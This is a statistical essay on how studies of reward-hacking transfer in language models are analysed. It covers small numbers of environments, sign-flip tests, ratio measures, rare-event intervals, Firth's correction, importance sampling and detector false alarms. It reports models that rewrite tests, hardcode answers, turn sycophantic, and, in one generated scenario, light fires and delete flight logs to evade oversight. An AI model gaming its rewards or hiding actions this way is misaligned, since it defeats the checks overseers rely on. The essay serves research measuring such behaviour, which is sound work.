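The four gains are 1, 5, 8 and 19 points, with a mean of 8.25, a standard deviation of 7.7 and a standard error of 3.9. With the t multiplier for four clusters (3.18), the 95% interval for the average gain across datasets of this kind runs from about −4 to 20.5 points. The 95% prediction interval for one new dataset is wider, from about −19 to 36 points, because it also includes how much single datasets differ from the average.

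The result does not depend heavily on the two assumed figures. The true gains must both lie between 1 and 19 points, and the interval for the average includes zero unless those two gains average more than 15 points.

Leaving out one dataset at a time shows where the average comes from:

| Dataset left out | Mean gain of the rest (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.25 |
| Email assistant (1) | 10.7 |
| Approval (5, assumed) | 9.3 |
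| Reward (8, assumed) | 8.3 |
| Code selection (19) | 4.7 |

Code selection accounts for 19 of the 33 points, and removing it lowers the mean by more than 40%. Removing any other dataset changes the mean by no more than 2.5 points.

The four datasets may provide fewer than four independent observations, because the approval and reward datasets have nearly the same description. Both offer an ethical action and an unethical one that is rewarded. If they count as one environment with a gain of 6.5 points, there are three observations, and the interval widens to about −14 to 32 points.

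None of this undermines the claim in the study's title, which is only that hacking *can* generalise. One dataset with a clear rise is enough to support that. With 100 attempts before training and 100 after, for example, a rise in the hack rate on code selection from 10% to 29% would be 3.5 standard errors above zero. Readers go wrong when they take 2.6 as an estimate of how much hacking would rise elsewhere.

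### The sign-flip test and its floor

The t interval assumes that gains follow a bell curve, which four numbers are too few to check. A sign-flip test does not make this assumption. It is the exact version of the wild cluster bootstrap, using every possible pattern of signs instead of a random selection.

If training has no effect on hacking, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary. Swapping them in one dataset turns a gain of 19 points into a fall of 19 points. Each of the four datasets can have either sign, so there are 2⁴ = 16 equally likely patterns. The p-value is the share of these patterns whose average change is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

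In the GPT-3.5 study all four gains are positive, so any pattern with mixed signs brings the average closer to zero. Of the 16 sign patterns, only all positive and all negative are as extreme as the real data. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125, whatever the true sizes of the two assumed gains.

That is also the lowest p-value four environments can produce. Gains of 90 points in every dataset would give 0.125 too, as would a million attempts per dataset. In general the floor is 2/2ᴳ for G environments:

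| Environments | Sign patterns | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

The result needs at least six environments to reach significance at the 5% level, and with exactly six, hacking must rise in all of them. A single fall, however small, raises the p-value to at least 4/64, or 0.063. With seven environments, the p-value can still be below 0.05 if hacking falls slightly in one and rises in the rest.

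Researchers who commit in advance to testing only for a rise can halve these figures, so five environments would be enough. Four would still not be enough, at 0.063.

A t-test has no minimum p-value, even with four environments. Gains of 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3 points would give a p-value far below 0.001, because the test assumes that gains follow a bell curve, and under that assumption gains this close together and this far from zero are very unlikely by chance. With the gains assumed here, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.12, almost the same as the sign-flip test. If the two tests disagree sharply with only four environments, the bell-curve assumption is the reason.

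### What "2.6 times" could mean

There are at least two ways to calculate an average ratio. One is to divide the average hack rate after training by the average hack rate before training. Another is to calculate a ratio for each dataset and average the ratios. The study's statement that the model hacks "on average 2.6x more frequently" fits either method.

The choice can matter a great deal. The table uses the gains from the previous calculation and two invented sets of starting rates:

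| | Code selection starts high | Code selection starts low |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | 1% to 2% | 10% to 11% |
| Approval | 5% to 10% | 5% to 10% |
| Reward | 5% to 13% | 5% to 13% |
| Code selection | 10% to 29% | 1% to 20% |
| Average gain (points) | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Ratio of averages | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Average of ratios | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Ratio of averages without code selection | 2.3 | 1.7 |

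The average of ratios rises to 6.4 in the second column because one dataset, code selection, has a ratio of 20. A low starting rate makes a ratio both large and unreliable, since a few chance hacks before training can halve it. If the starting rate is zero, the ratio is undefined.

The ratio of averages is steadier, but it doesn't show which datasets changed. A difference in percentage points shows how many extra hacks to expect per 100 attempts, which is usually what someone deploying a model needs to know. It can understate a change in a rare behaviour, since a tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one point. Publishing both rates for every dataset lets readers calculate whichever measure they want.

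*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), a follow-up by the GPT-3.5 study's lead author, shows how starting rates can affect a real comparison. It tested open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning in eight settings, two of them adapted from the GPT-3.5 study. Hack rates rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings (a ratio of about 4.0) and 43% in the others (about 1.4).

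Part of that may be stronger transfer to coding, since the models had trained on coding problems. But the researchers also note that the earlier models struggled with some of the more complicated settings, such as a command-line data-entry task, and could not get far enough to hack. A model too weak to hack starts with a very low hacking rate, so its ratio will rise sharply once it becomes more capable, even if it is no more inclined to hack when it can.

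### Code selection under other kinds of training

Code selection contributes more than half of the total gain, so it matters whether its gain is repeatable. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* reports two other experiments that are relevant to this question.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on answers that GPT-4 had written, including hacks with the reasoning behind them. Hacking rose on every held-out dataset except code selection. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own answers that agreed with a user's opinion. Hacking rose on every dataset except code selection and the email assistant, which the researchers thought were least like the training data.

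The dataset with the largest gain under expert iteration showed no positive transfer under two other kinds of training. This may be because expert iteration used many more examples and every prompt in it was hackable, while about half the prompts in the GPT-4 experiment were not. Chance in one training run may also explain part of the 19-point gain. Separating these explanations would take repeated runs of each kind of training.

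The leave-one-out mean of 4.7 points is therefore worth reporting beside the mean of 8.25. The headline figure should still include code selection, because choosing which datasets to exclude after seeing the results introduces its own bias.

### Countdown-Code: one or two coding benchmarks

Newer studies have larger effects and stronger models, but often no more environments. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept any answer.

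The researchers first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to cheat, and then applied reinforcement learning on the puzzle. To measure transfer, they tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, showing them up to three test cases per problem. The hack rate rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For a third model, Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

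All three models rose, but they all faced HumanEval, so this is still one environment.

The researchers also tested the models on harder problems from LeetCodeDataset, where the hack rates after training were 14%, 10% and 10%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate therefore rose by 35 points on one benchmark and at most 14 on the other. With two observations, the t multiplier is 12.7, and the 95% interval for the average gain is about 24.5 ± 133 points. This interval is uninformative because it includes every possible change in a hack rate, from −100 to +100 points. A sign-flip test on two observations cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

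The two benchmarks also resemble each other and the training environment, since all use the same two-file format and ask for Python code. But the hacks differed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overwrote the test in the puzzle, while on HumanEval the models hardcoded answers to the visible test cases. Khalifa and colleagues argue that the models generalised a disposition to exploit rewards. The change of technique supports this, because a model that had only memorised the first hack would have tried it again.

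The study's hack rate counts only solutions that pass the visible tests, an unusual denominator that complicates comparison with other studies. The researchers chose it so that a model too weak to pass any test would not look honest. But the rate can rise when honest solutions become rarer. In an extreme case, three hacks and 97 honest passes give a rate of 3%, while three hacks and five honest passes give 38%. Publishing the numbers of hacks and attempts as well would show how much of the rise comes from additional hacking.

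### Three domains and six pairings

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied transfer across three domains: sycophancy (putting agreement with users ahead of accuracy), needlessly long answers, and code that games its tests. They trained models to exploit a reward model, which scores answers by predicting people's preferences.

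Training a model to hack only in code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training only on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. These are gains of 22.5 and 24.1 percentage points, or ratios of 1.6 and 6.7. The ratios would suggest that transfer runs mostly from sycophancy to code, even though the percentage-point gains are almost the same in both directions. The researchers describe the first result as "22.5% higher sycophancy", but that figure is the percentage-point difference, and the relative rise is 62%.

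Three domains allow six pairings of a training domain with a different test domain. The six gains are not independent, because every domain appears in four of the pairings. A sign-flip test that treated them as independent could reach a p-value as low as 0.031. Flipping both gains in each test domain together leaves eight sign patterns, which raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.25.

The study also contains evidence that two of its three domains, sycophancy and long answers, overlap. Beigi and colleagues trained detectors to recognise hacks in one domain and tested them in the others. Each score is the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine answer above a random hack, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors scored 0.75 to 0.77 when moved between sycophancy and long answers, close to their scores in their own domains, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when moved to or from code. By this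 measure, the three domains provide little more variety than two would.

### Thousands of scenarios from one template

A language model can write environments much faster than people can, but that may not solve the shortage. In another experiment, researchers had OpenAI's o3 generate 8,993 scenarios for training and testing reward hacking. In one scenario, an AI system flies a drone through a building after a fire and earns a point for each hot spot it records. It can earn more by lighting new fires with the drone's torch, then deleting the torch from the flight log.

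The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 scenarios where hacks do minor harm, then tested it on scenarios where hacks do serious harm and the model must also evade oversight. Its hack rate rose from 28% to 78%. With about 300 hackable scenarios in the test, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 43 to 57 percentage points for the increase.

The effective number of independent environments depends on the claim. It is close to 300 for claims about more scenarios from the same generator, because each scenario has its own story, commands and reward rule. It is closer to one for claims about environments in general, because every scenario follows the same template, a single prompt that explains how the reward works, lists the available commands and asks for a sequence of them. The test scenarios also follow this template, though they differ from the training scenarios in harm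 and sometimes in oversight.

Scenarios that share a template give less information than independent ones, and the design effect measures how much less. If only 5% of the variance in outcomes lay between templates, 300 scenarios from one template would give about as much information as 19 independent ones. One cannot tell from a single template's data whether the true share is 5% or 50%.

The 95% interval for the rise from 28% to 78% would include zero only if gains varied between templates with a standard deviation of at least about 25 points. That is three times the standard deviation assumed for the four GPT-3.5 datasets, so this result is fairly robust to differences between templates.

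A second result is less certain. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 only on scenarios without oversight, its hack rate on serious-harm scenarios with oversight rose from 23% to 50%. A standard deviation of about 13 points between templates would be enough for the interval around this increase to include zero. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed very little transfer in this test.

The starting rates also show roughly how much results vary by chance within the template. Untrained GPT-4.1 hacked in 28% of scenarios in one comparison and 23% in the other, apparently in the same setting. Two samples of 300 would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in six.

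A second generator with a different format would help with the template problem, unlike a larger batch from the same generator. A model trained only on the unhackable versions of the same scenarios would also be useful. It would learn to read the reward rule and issue commands without learning to hack, so it would show how much of the gain comes from familiarity with the format.

Smaller test sets can have the same weakness. In the sales setting used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues in 2026, a model must decide whether to record invalid sales to meet a quota. Each result comes from 100 runs of the same prompt, which count as one observation for a claim about sales tasks in general. Two of their eight settings use the same coding template, with easier and harder problems.

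### Evidence from a consistent direction

Defenders of these studies can reply that readers should judge them together. Four rises out of four is weak evidence on its own, but similar rises keep appearing with other models, training methods and hacks.

The 2026 follow-up by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues strengthens this case. It found more hacking after reinforcement learning in all four pairs of models compared, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, hacking rose in seven of the eight settings. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.07. The sign-flip test, which also uses the sizes of the changes, would give a p-value of 0.016 if the change in the eighth setting was smaller than every rise.

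Pooling several studies gives stronger evidence than testing one study alone. Hacking rose in all eight environments: the four GPT-3.5 datasets, HumanEval, the two transfers between sycophancy and code, and the serious-harm scenarios. The two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008.

But the p-value depends on whether those eight environments are separate. Code selection, HumanEval and code gaming all involve code that passes visible tests without solving the task, so they arguably share an exploit type. The approval and reward datasets are also similar to each other. Merging each group into one environment leaves five environments and gives a p-value of 0.063.

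Selection also makes the pooled result look stronger. Researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that finds transfer, and the eight rises exclude some failures from the same studies. For instance, transfer to the test datasets was poor when GPT-3.5's prompt contained 20 high-scoring answers, some of them hacks and some honest.

Hack rates often start near zero, where they have far more room to rise than to fall, so almost any disturbance to a model's behaviour could increase hacking. This is a real possibility, because fine-tuning on honest answers increased hacking in the GPT-3.5 study. A consistent rise may therefore show only that fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, not that learning to hack in one place causes hacking elsewhere.

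Comparisons that keep the amount of training the same are better evidence on this point. Khalifa and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different penalties for hacking the puzzle. As the penalty increased, the hack rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. General side effects of training cannot easily explain that pattern, because every version was trained in the same way on the same puzzles. The results are good evidence that hacking in training causes hacking on these two benchmarks, but the benchmarks are so few and so similar that the size of the effect in other environments remains almost as uncertain as before.

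## Two hacks in ten thousand attempts: EleutherAI's early checkpoints

Standard formulas are also unreliable when a model almost never hacks. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a study of whether researchers can tell that a model is on course to reward hack before it does so often enough for them to notice. At the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), the model hacked twice in about 10,000 attempts.

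The researchers used coding problems with deliberately flawed scorers. Each flaw belongs to one of 26 exploit types. For example, some scorers leave the expected answers where a solution can read them, and others skip the tests under certain conditions. The problem text hints at the flaw. A solution counts as a hack if it passes the flawed scorer but fails a second, sound one.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on example hacks of 14 types and tested it on ten others, after dropping two types with poor problems. They trained it by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, which made the experiments cheaper and the learning curve more predictable. The checkpoints were log-spaced, so they were close together at the start of training and further apart later. The model made 64 attempts per problem at each of the first five checkpoints, but only three attempts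 per problem at each of the last three, where hacks were common.

| Checkpoint | Hack rate, all types | Hack rate, four late types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0 |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0 |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 76 | 35% | 33% |
| 100 | 44% | 39% |
| 228 | 61% | 44% |

The two hacks at checkpoint 1 belonged to different exploit types. Four other types, which are generally more complicated, produced no hacks until checkpoint 25. The published rate of 0.029% fits two hacks in about 6,900 attempts better than two in 10,000. The calculations below use 10,000 attempts. Using 6,900 would raise every limit by about 45%.

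### Exact and Wilson intervals

Two hacks in 10,000 attempts is a rate of 0.02%. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.008% to 0.048%. The lower limit is impossible and the upper limit is too low. The formula assumes that the number of hacks would vary symmetrically around two if researchers repeated the study, but the number cannot fall below zero and could reach five or six.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, avoids this assumption by working directly with the probabilities of each count. Its upper limit is the hack rate p at which two or fewer hacks in n attempts would happen only 2.5% of the time. Adding the probabilities of zero, one and two hacks gives the equation

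(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + [n(n − 1)/2]p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² = 0.025

For n = 10,000, the upper limit is 0.072%, a rate at which the model would hack 7.2 times on average. The lower limit is 0.0024%, the rate at which two or more hacks would happen only 2.5% of the time.

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed rate r. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the limits

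[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For two hacks in 10,000 attempts, the Wilson interval is 0.0055% to 0.073%. Its centre is close to the hack rate after adding four attempts, two of them hacks, to the data.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. But their main simulations drew true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, so hardly any were close to 0.02%. The Wilson interval can do badly with very rare events. If the true rate were 0.0017%, a model would hack at least once in 10,000 attempts about 16% of the time. The Wilson interval would exclude the true rate in all of those cases, so its coverage would be about 84%. The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95% if attempts are independent, so it is the safer choice for rare hacks. For two hacks in 10,000 attempts, the two intervals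 have almost the same upper limit.

The exact interval spans a factor of 30. If the model made a million attempts at similar problems, the expected number of hacks could be anywhere from 24 to 720.

### No hacks at all: the rule of three

For a count of zero, the exact method still works and becomes very simple. The probability of no hacks in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

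(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 1,000 attempts without a hack, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.3%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99%, the limit is about 4.6/n. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% in each tail, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n.

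The four late types had 62 problems with 64 attempts each, or 3,968 attempts per checkpoint. None of these attempts produced a hack at checkpoint 1, so the upper limit on the hack rate for these types is about 0.076%. That is well above the 0.02% observed across all types, so the absence of hacks is not evidence that these types were harder to exploit. If all attempts were equally likely to produce a hack, both hacks would fall outside the late types about 36% of the time.

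By checkpoint 6 the evidence is stronger. At the overall rate of 0.3%, we would expect about 12 hacks in 3,968 attempts, but there were still none. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, though, because the researchers grouped these four types after seeing that they had no early hacks.

The rule can give an alarmingly high upper limit just because there are few attempts. A type with 960 attempts and no hacks has an upper limit of 0.31%, over four times the exact upper limit for all types together. The same problem arises in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance favours the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and that the rule can make some of them look more frequent than they are.

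### Fifteen problems or 960 attempts

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each of 15 problems and never hacks. Treating the 960 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.31%. But if the model hacks each problem either every time or never, the effective sample size is 15, and solving (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 18%.

The true situation probably lies between these cases. We can explore it by supposing that only some problems are vulnerable and that the model hacks at the same rate on each of them. The table shows how the upper limit depends on that rate.

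| Hack rate in vulnerable problems | Upper limit on share of problems that are vulnerable | Upper limit on average hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 100% | 0.31% |
| 1% | 38% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 18% | 9% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

The design effect from METR's o3 tests describes the same problem, but its formula needs an intraclass correlation, which cannot be estimated from a dataset without hacks, so evidence about clustering has to come from elsewhere. At checkpoint 1, the two hacks were in different exploit types and therefore in different problems, so the model hacked once in 64 attempts at each. Those two problems were clearly not all-or-nothing, but others might be, and behaviour might become more consistent later in training.

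The limit of 0.31% on the average hack rate is appropriate if the claim concerns only these 15 problems. A claim about new problems of the same type would be better supported by spreading the attempts over more problems. Four attempts at each of 240 problems would total 960, the same as 64 attempts at each of 15, but would reduce the all-or-nothing limit from 18% to 1.2%. Even then, the result would apply only to problems of that type written in that format.

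### Why fold increases fail at zero

Suppose a trained model hacks five times in 1,000 attempts and the comparison model never does. The transfer gain is 0.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the two rates is undefined. A common fix is to add a small number to each count, but the resulting ratio depends almost entirely on which number the analyst chooses. Adding 0.1 gives 5.1/0.1, a 51-fold increase. Adding 0.5 gives 5.5/0.5, an 11-fold increase, and adding 1 gives 6/1, a sixfold increase.

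Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, compared methods for medical studies in which one group has no events. They found that intervals from small samples are sensitive to the method. They also warned against the bootstrap, because resampling a group with no events always gives no events.

The example gives little information about the ratio of hack rates. If the trained model's hack rate is R times the comparison model's, and hacks are rare, each hack comes from the trained model with probability R/(1 + R). The probability that all five come from the trained model is [R/(1 + R)]⁵, which equals 0.025 when R is about 0.92. The exact 95% interval for the ratio therefore runs from 0.92 to infinity and includes 1, which means no increase. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06, which is also not significant at the 5% level.

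Möller and Ahrenfeldt point out that a comparison can still be strong evidence when one group has zero events. In EleutherAI's late types, the hack rate rose from zero to 44%, which chance cannot explain. The fold increase is undefined, but the difference of 44 percentage points is easy to interpret. The ratio is also unreliable when the baseline is just above zero. A rise from two in 10,000 to 61% is about 3,000-fold, but the exact interval for the baseline alone allows anything from about 850-fold to 25,000-fold. The difference is about 61 points across that whole interval.

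### Separation and Firth's correction

Analysts often use logistic regression to compare hack rates while adjusting for other variables, such as the exploit type. The model for a simple comparison is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + bx

where p is the probability of a hack and x is 1 for the trained model and 0 for the comparison model. The left side is the log-odds of a hack, and eᵇ is the odds ratio, which is nearly the same as the ratio of hack rates when hacks are rare.

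The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the a and b that make the observed data most probable. If the comparison model never hacks, its estimated hack rate is zero. Its log-odds are then minus infinity, so a is minus infinity and b is plus infinity. This is called separation, which Geroldinger, Blagus and colleagues (2022), in *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*, define as data in which some combination of the explanatory variables perfectly predicts the outcome. It is more common with small samples, rare outcomes and strong effects.

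Statistical software may still print a finite estimate. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* explains that this estimate depends on when the program stops searching and that its standard error becomes very large. A regression table could therefore show a p-value near 1 for a rise from zero to 44%. Adding a separate term for each exploit type makes the problem more likely, since any type without hacks can cause it.

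Firth's correction gives a finite estimate by multiplying the likelihood by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. This penalty falls toward zero as a coefficient heads toward infinity, so the product peaks at a finite value.

According to *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016), Firth's correction for a comparison of two groups is equivalent to adding 0.5 to each of the four counts of hacks and non-hacks. In the example of five hacks against none, it gives an odds ratio of about 11. Adding 0.5 is better justified than adding 0.1, because Firth designed the penalty to reduce bias in the coefficients. The estimate is still imprecise, and a simple interval based on the corrected counts runs from about 0.6 to 200.

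The correction also pushes predicted probabilities toward 50%, which inflates them when hacks are rare. It turns five hacks in 2,000 attempts into six in 2,002, overstating the overall hack rate by 20%. Puhr and colleagues propose two solutions. One keeps Firth's estimate of b but recalculates a so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. The other adds a variable that distinguishes real observations from artificial ones.

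Another option is to keep sampling until the comparison model hacks. *Bring More Data!* found that this works adequately but is less efficient than Firth's correction. At a rate of 0.02%, the first hack would take 5,000 attempts on average.

None of this deals with clustering. Geroldinger and colleagues extend Firth's correction to a regression method for clustered yes-or-no data, and they also correct the standard errors for small numbers of clusters. In their simulations, the extensions produced finite estimates much more often than the ordinary method, with similar or better accuracy.

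### Importance sampling

When hacks are very rare, direct sampling needs many attempts to observe them. Importance sampling is meant to reduce that number by drawing samples from a different source, called the proposal distribution, in which hacks are more common. To correct for the change, it weights each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

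EleutherAI's researchers applied this to the model's reasoning. They fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS-20B directly on hacks of the test types, leaving out any reasoning. They then let this copy reason, took the opening words and had the model under study continue from there. The estimated hack rate for one problem is

(1/m) × Σᵢ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where m is the number of attempts and Eᵢ is 1 if attempt i ends in a hack and 0 otherwise. The opening words are yᵢ, p(yᵢ) is the probability that the model under study would have written them unprompted, and q(yᵢ) is the probability that the fine-tuned copy would.

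Suppose that in one of every 10,000 attempts the model opens with a plan to cheat, and that it hacks in half of those. These hacks add 0.005 percentage points to its hack rate. If the proposal opens that way in 10% of attempts, 1,000 attempts from it will include about 100 such openings and 50 hacks. Each hack has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.005%, the correct value. With direct sampling, it would take about 20,000 attempts to get one such hack.

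Suppose the model also hacks by a second route. It opens with ordinary reasoning in 90% of attempts and ends up hacking in 0.02% of those, which adds 0.018 percentage points to its hack rate. If the proposal produces such an opening only once in a million attempts, researchers would need about 5 billion attempts to see one of these hacks. Its weight of 900,000 would keep the estimate correct on average over endless repeats of the study, but almost every actual study would report 0.005% instead of 0.023%.

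EleutherAI's estimates were much further off:

| Checkpoint | Rate from direct sampling | Importance sampling estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% | About 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 35% | 140% | 4 times too high |
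| 100 | 44% | 110% | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 61% | 110% | 1.8 times too high |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of roughly 100 to 100,000. Chance in the direct sampling cannot explain this, since even the lower limit of the exact confidence interval at checkpoint 1, 0.0024%, is about 8,000 times the estimate. The estimates were also erratic, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the sampled rate rose by half. An early estimate typically depended on one to ten hacks with very different weights. Some later estimates exceed 100% because the formula does not cap the weighted average at 1.

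The estimates were too low mainly because most early hacks came about in a way that the proposal misses. The researchers searched the reasoning behind directly sampled hacks for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". Such words were absent from the reasoning for three of the four hacks examined from checkpoint 6, 35 of 56 from checkpoint 15, and only 32 of 192 from checkpoint 44. The early hacks looked accidental, while the proposal supplied reasoning that was about exploits from the start. Four hacks are weak evidence on their own, but the later samples show the same trend.

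Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, explain this kind of failure mathematically. Estimating the probability of a rare event takes roughly eᴰ samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the event's natural routes differ from what the proposal produces. With far fewer samples, the estimate is very probably too low. Adding 5 to D multiplies the necessary sample by about 150. They also show that the variance among the samples is an unreliable warning sign, since a study that has missed the main route has no large weights to raise it.

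For the four late types, importance sampling seemed to do better. At checkpoint 25 it estimated a hack rate of 0.081%, compared with 0.099% from direct sampling. But the directly sampled rate corresponds to only about four hacks, with an exact interval of 0.03% to 0.26%. At checkpoint 1 the importance-sampling estimate for these types was about two in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

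The method can work with a better proposal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) estimated the rates of rare unwanted outputs by adjusting a model's internal activations to make such outputs more common. They chose the settings to keep the variance low and kept the proposal close to the original model, for example by switching back to it partway through an answer. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 0.01%.

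At much lower rates, estimates can fall to zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small models, and importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest ones. They argue that the best estimator depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and that a cautious safety audit may call for one that tends to overestimate. By that standard, EleutherAI's early estimates were wrong in the more dangerous direction, because they were too low.

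*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that needs no proposal. It samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort toward partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. This avoids a mismatch between two models, but it still needs a good signal of which partial answers are promising, and accidental hacks with ordinary reasoning may give little sign until the end.

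### A perfect AUC from sixteen cases

EleutherAI's researchers also tested whether the trend in the estimates could predict later hacking, even if the estimates were wrong. For each exploit type, they measured how steeply the importance sampling estimate rose over the first few checkpoints. They used this slope to predict whether the hack rate would exceed 10% at any point in training.

EleutherAI scored the predictions by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5. With two or three checkpoints of data, the method scored a perfect 1.00. An alternative that used reasoning from a different model family scored 0.82, and one that used reasoning written by Claude scored 0.52.

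The test had six positive cases and ten negative ones, which makes 60 pairs. If the cases were independent and the scores were random, a perfect ordering would have a probability of 1 in 8,008. But only two of the negatives came from the model trained on hacks. The other eight came from control models, which were trained on different material and never learned to hack.

A score that only detected which model had trained on hacks would put 48 of the 60 pairs in the right order. Guessing on the other 12 would add six more on average, for an AUC of 0.90. The method scored the same 0.90 at the earlier cutoff, where it had less data. Only the 12 pairs from the hack-trained model test whether the slope can distinguish exploit types within one training run. The method ordered all 12 correctly, which would happen by chance one time in 28. The comparison covered four methods at two cutoffs, so one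 such success is not very surprising.

A standard error calculated from perfectly ordered data would be zero, as it is for a hack rate of zero. An exact interval shows the uncertainty better. Correctly classifying two out of two negatives is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 16% to 100%. The researchers say that the task was too easy and that two such cases cannot support a confident conclusion. A proper test would need many training runs on similar data, only some of which lead to hacking.

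### When most flagged hacks are false alarms

These calculations assume that every hack is labelled correctly. This is fairly plausible for EleutherAI's data, because a solution counts as a hack only if it passes one scorer and fails the other. But in two exploit types, merely careless code could count as a hack, and the researchers left those types out of their main analyses. Many other studies use a language model to read transcripts and flag hacks, which introduces more errors.

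Suppose a model hacks in 0.5% of 10,000 attempts, and a detector catches every hack but also flags 1% of honest attempts. The detector flags 50 hacks and about 100 honest attempts, so a third of the flagged attempts are hacks. The flagged rate is 1.5%, three times the true rate. If the true rate were 0.02%, as at EleutherAI's first checkpoint, two of about 102 flagged attempts would be hacks.

In general, if the true rate is p, the detector catches a share s of hacks and it flags a share f of honest attempts, then

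flagged rate = sp + f(1 − p)

Rearranging gives p = (flagged rate − f)/(s − f), which corrects the estimate if s and f are known. When hacks are rare, small errors in f can change the corrected rate a lot. In the example, using 1.2% for f when the true value is 1% would lower the corrected rate from 0.5% to 0.3%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 verified honest attempts.

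Few datasets are that large. METR (2025) built a set of 10,919 labelled transcripts for testing detectors and released 7,179 of them. Human reviewers confirmed 1,014 transcripts in the full set as benign. The best detector caught 87% of reward hacks while flagging 5% of benign runs. If 0.5% of runs were hacks, only about 8% of the runs it flagged would be hacks. Another 8,229 transcripts are presumed benign, with an estimated label error of 6%. That implies about 490 wrong labels, though not all of these are necessarily hacks. By comparison, the whole dataset contains 103 confirmed cases of unprompted reward hacking.

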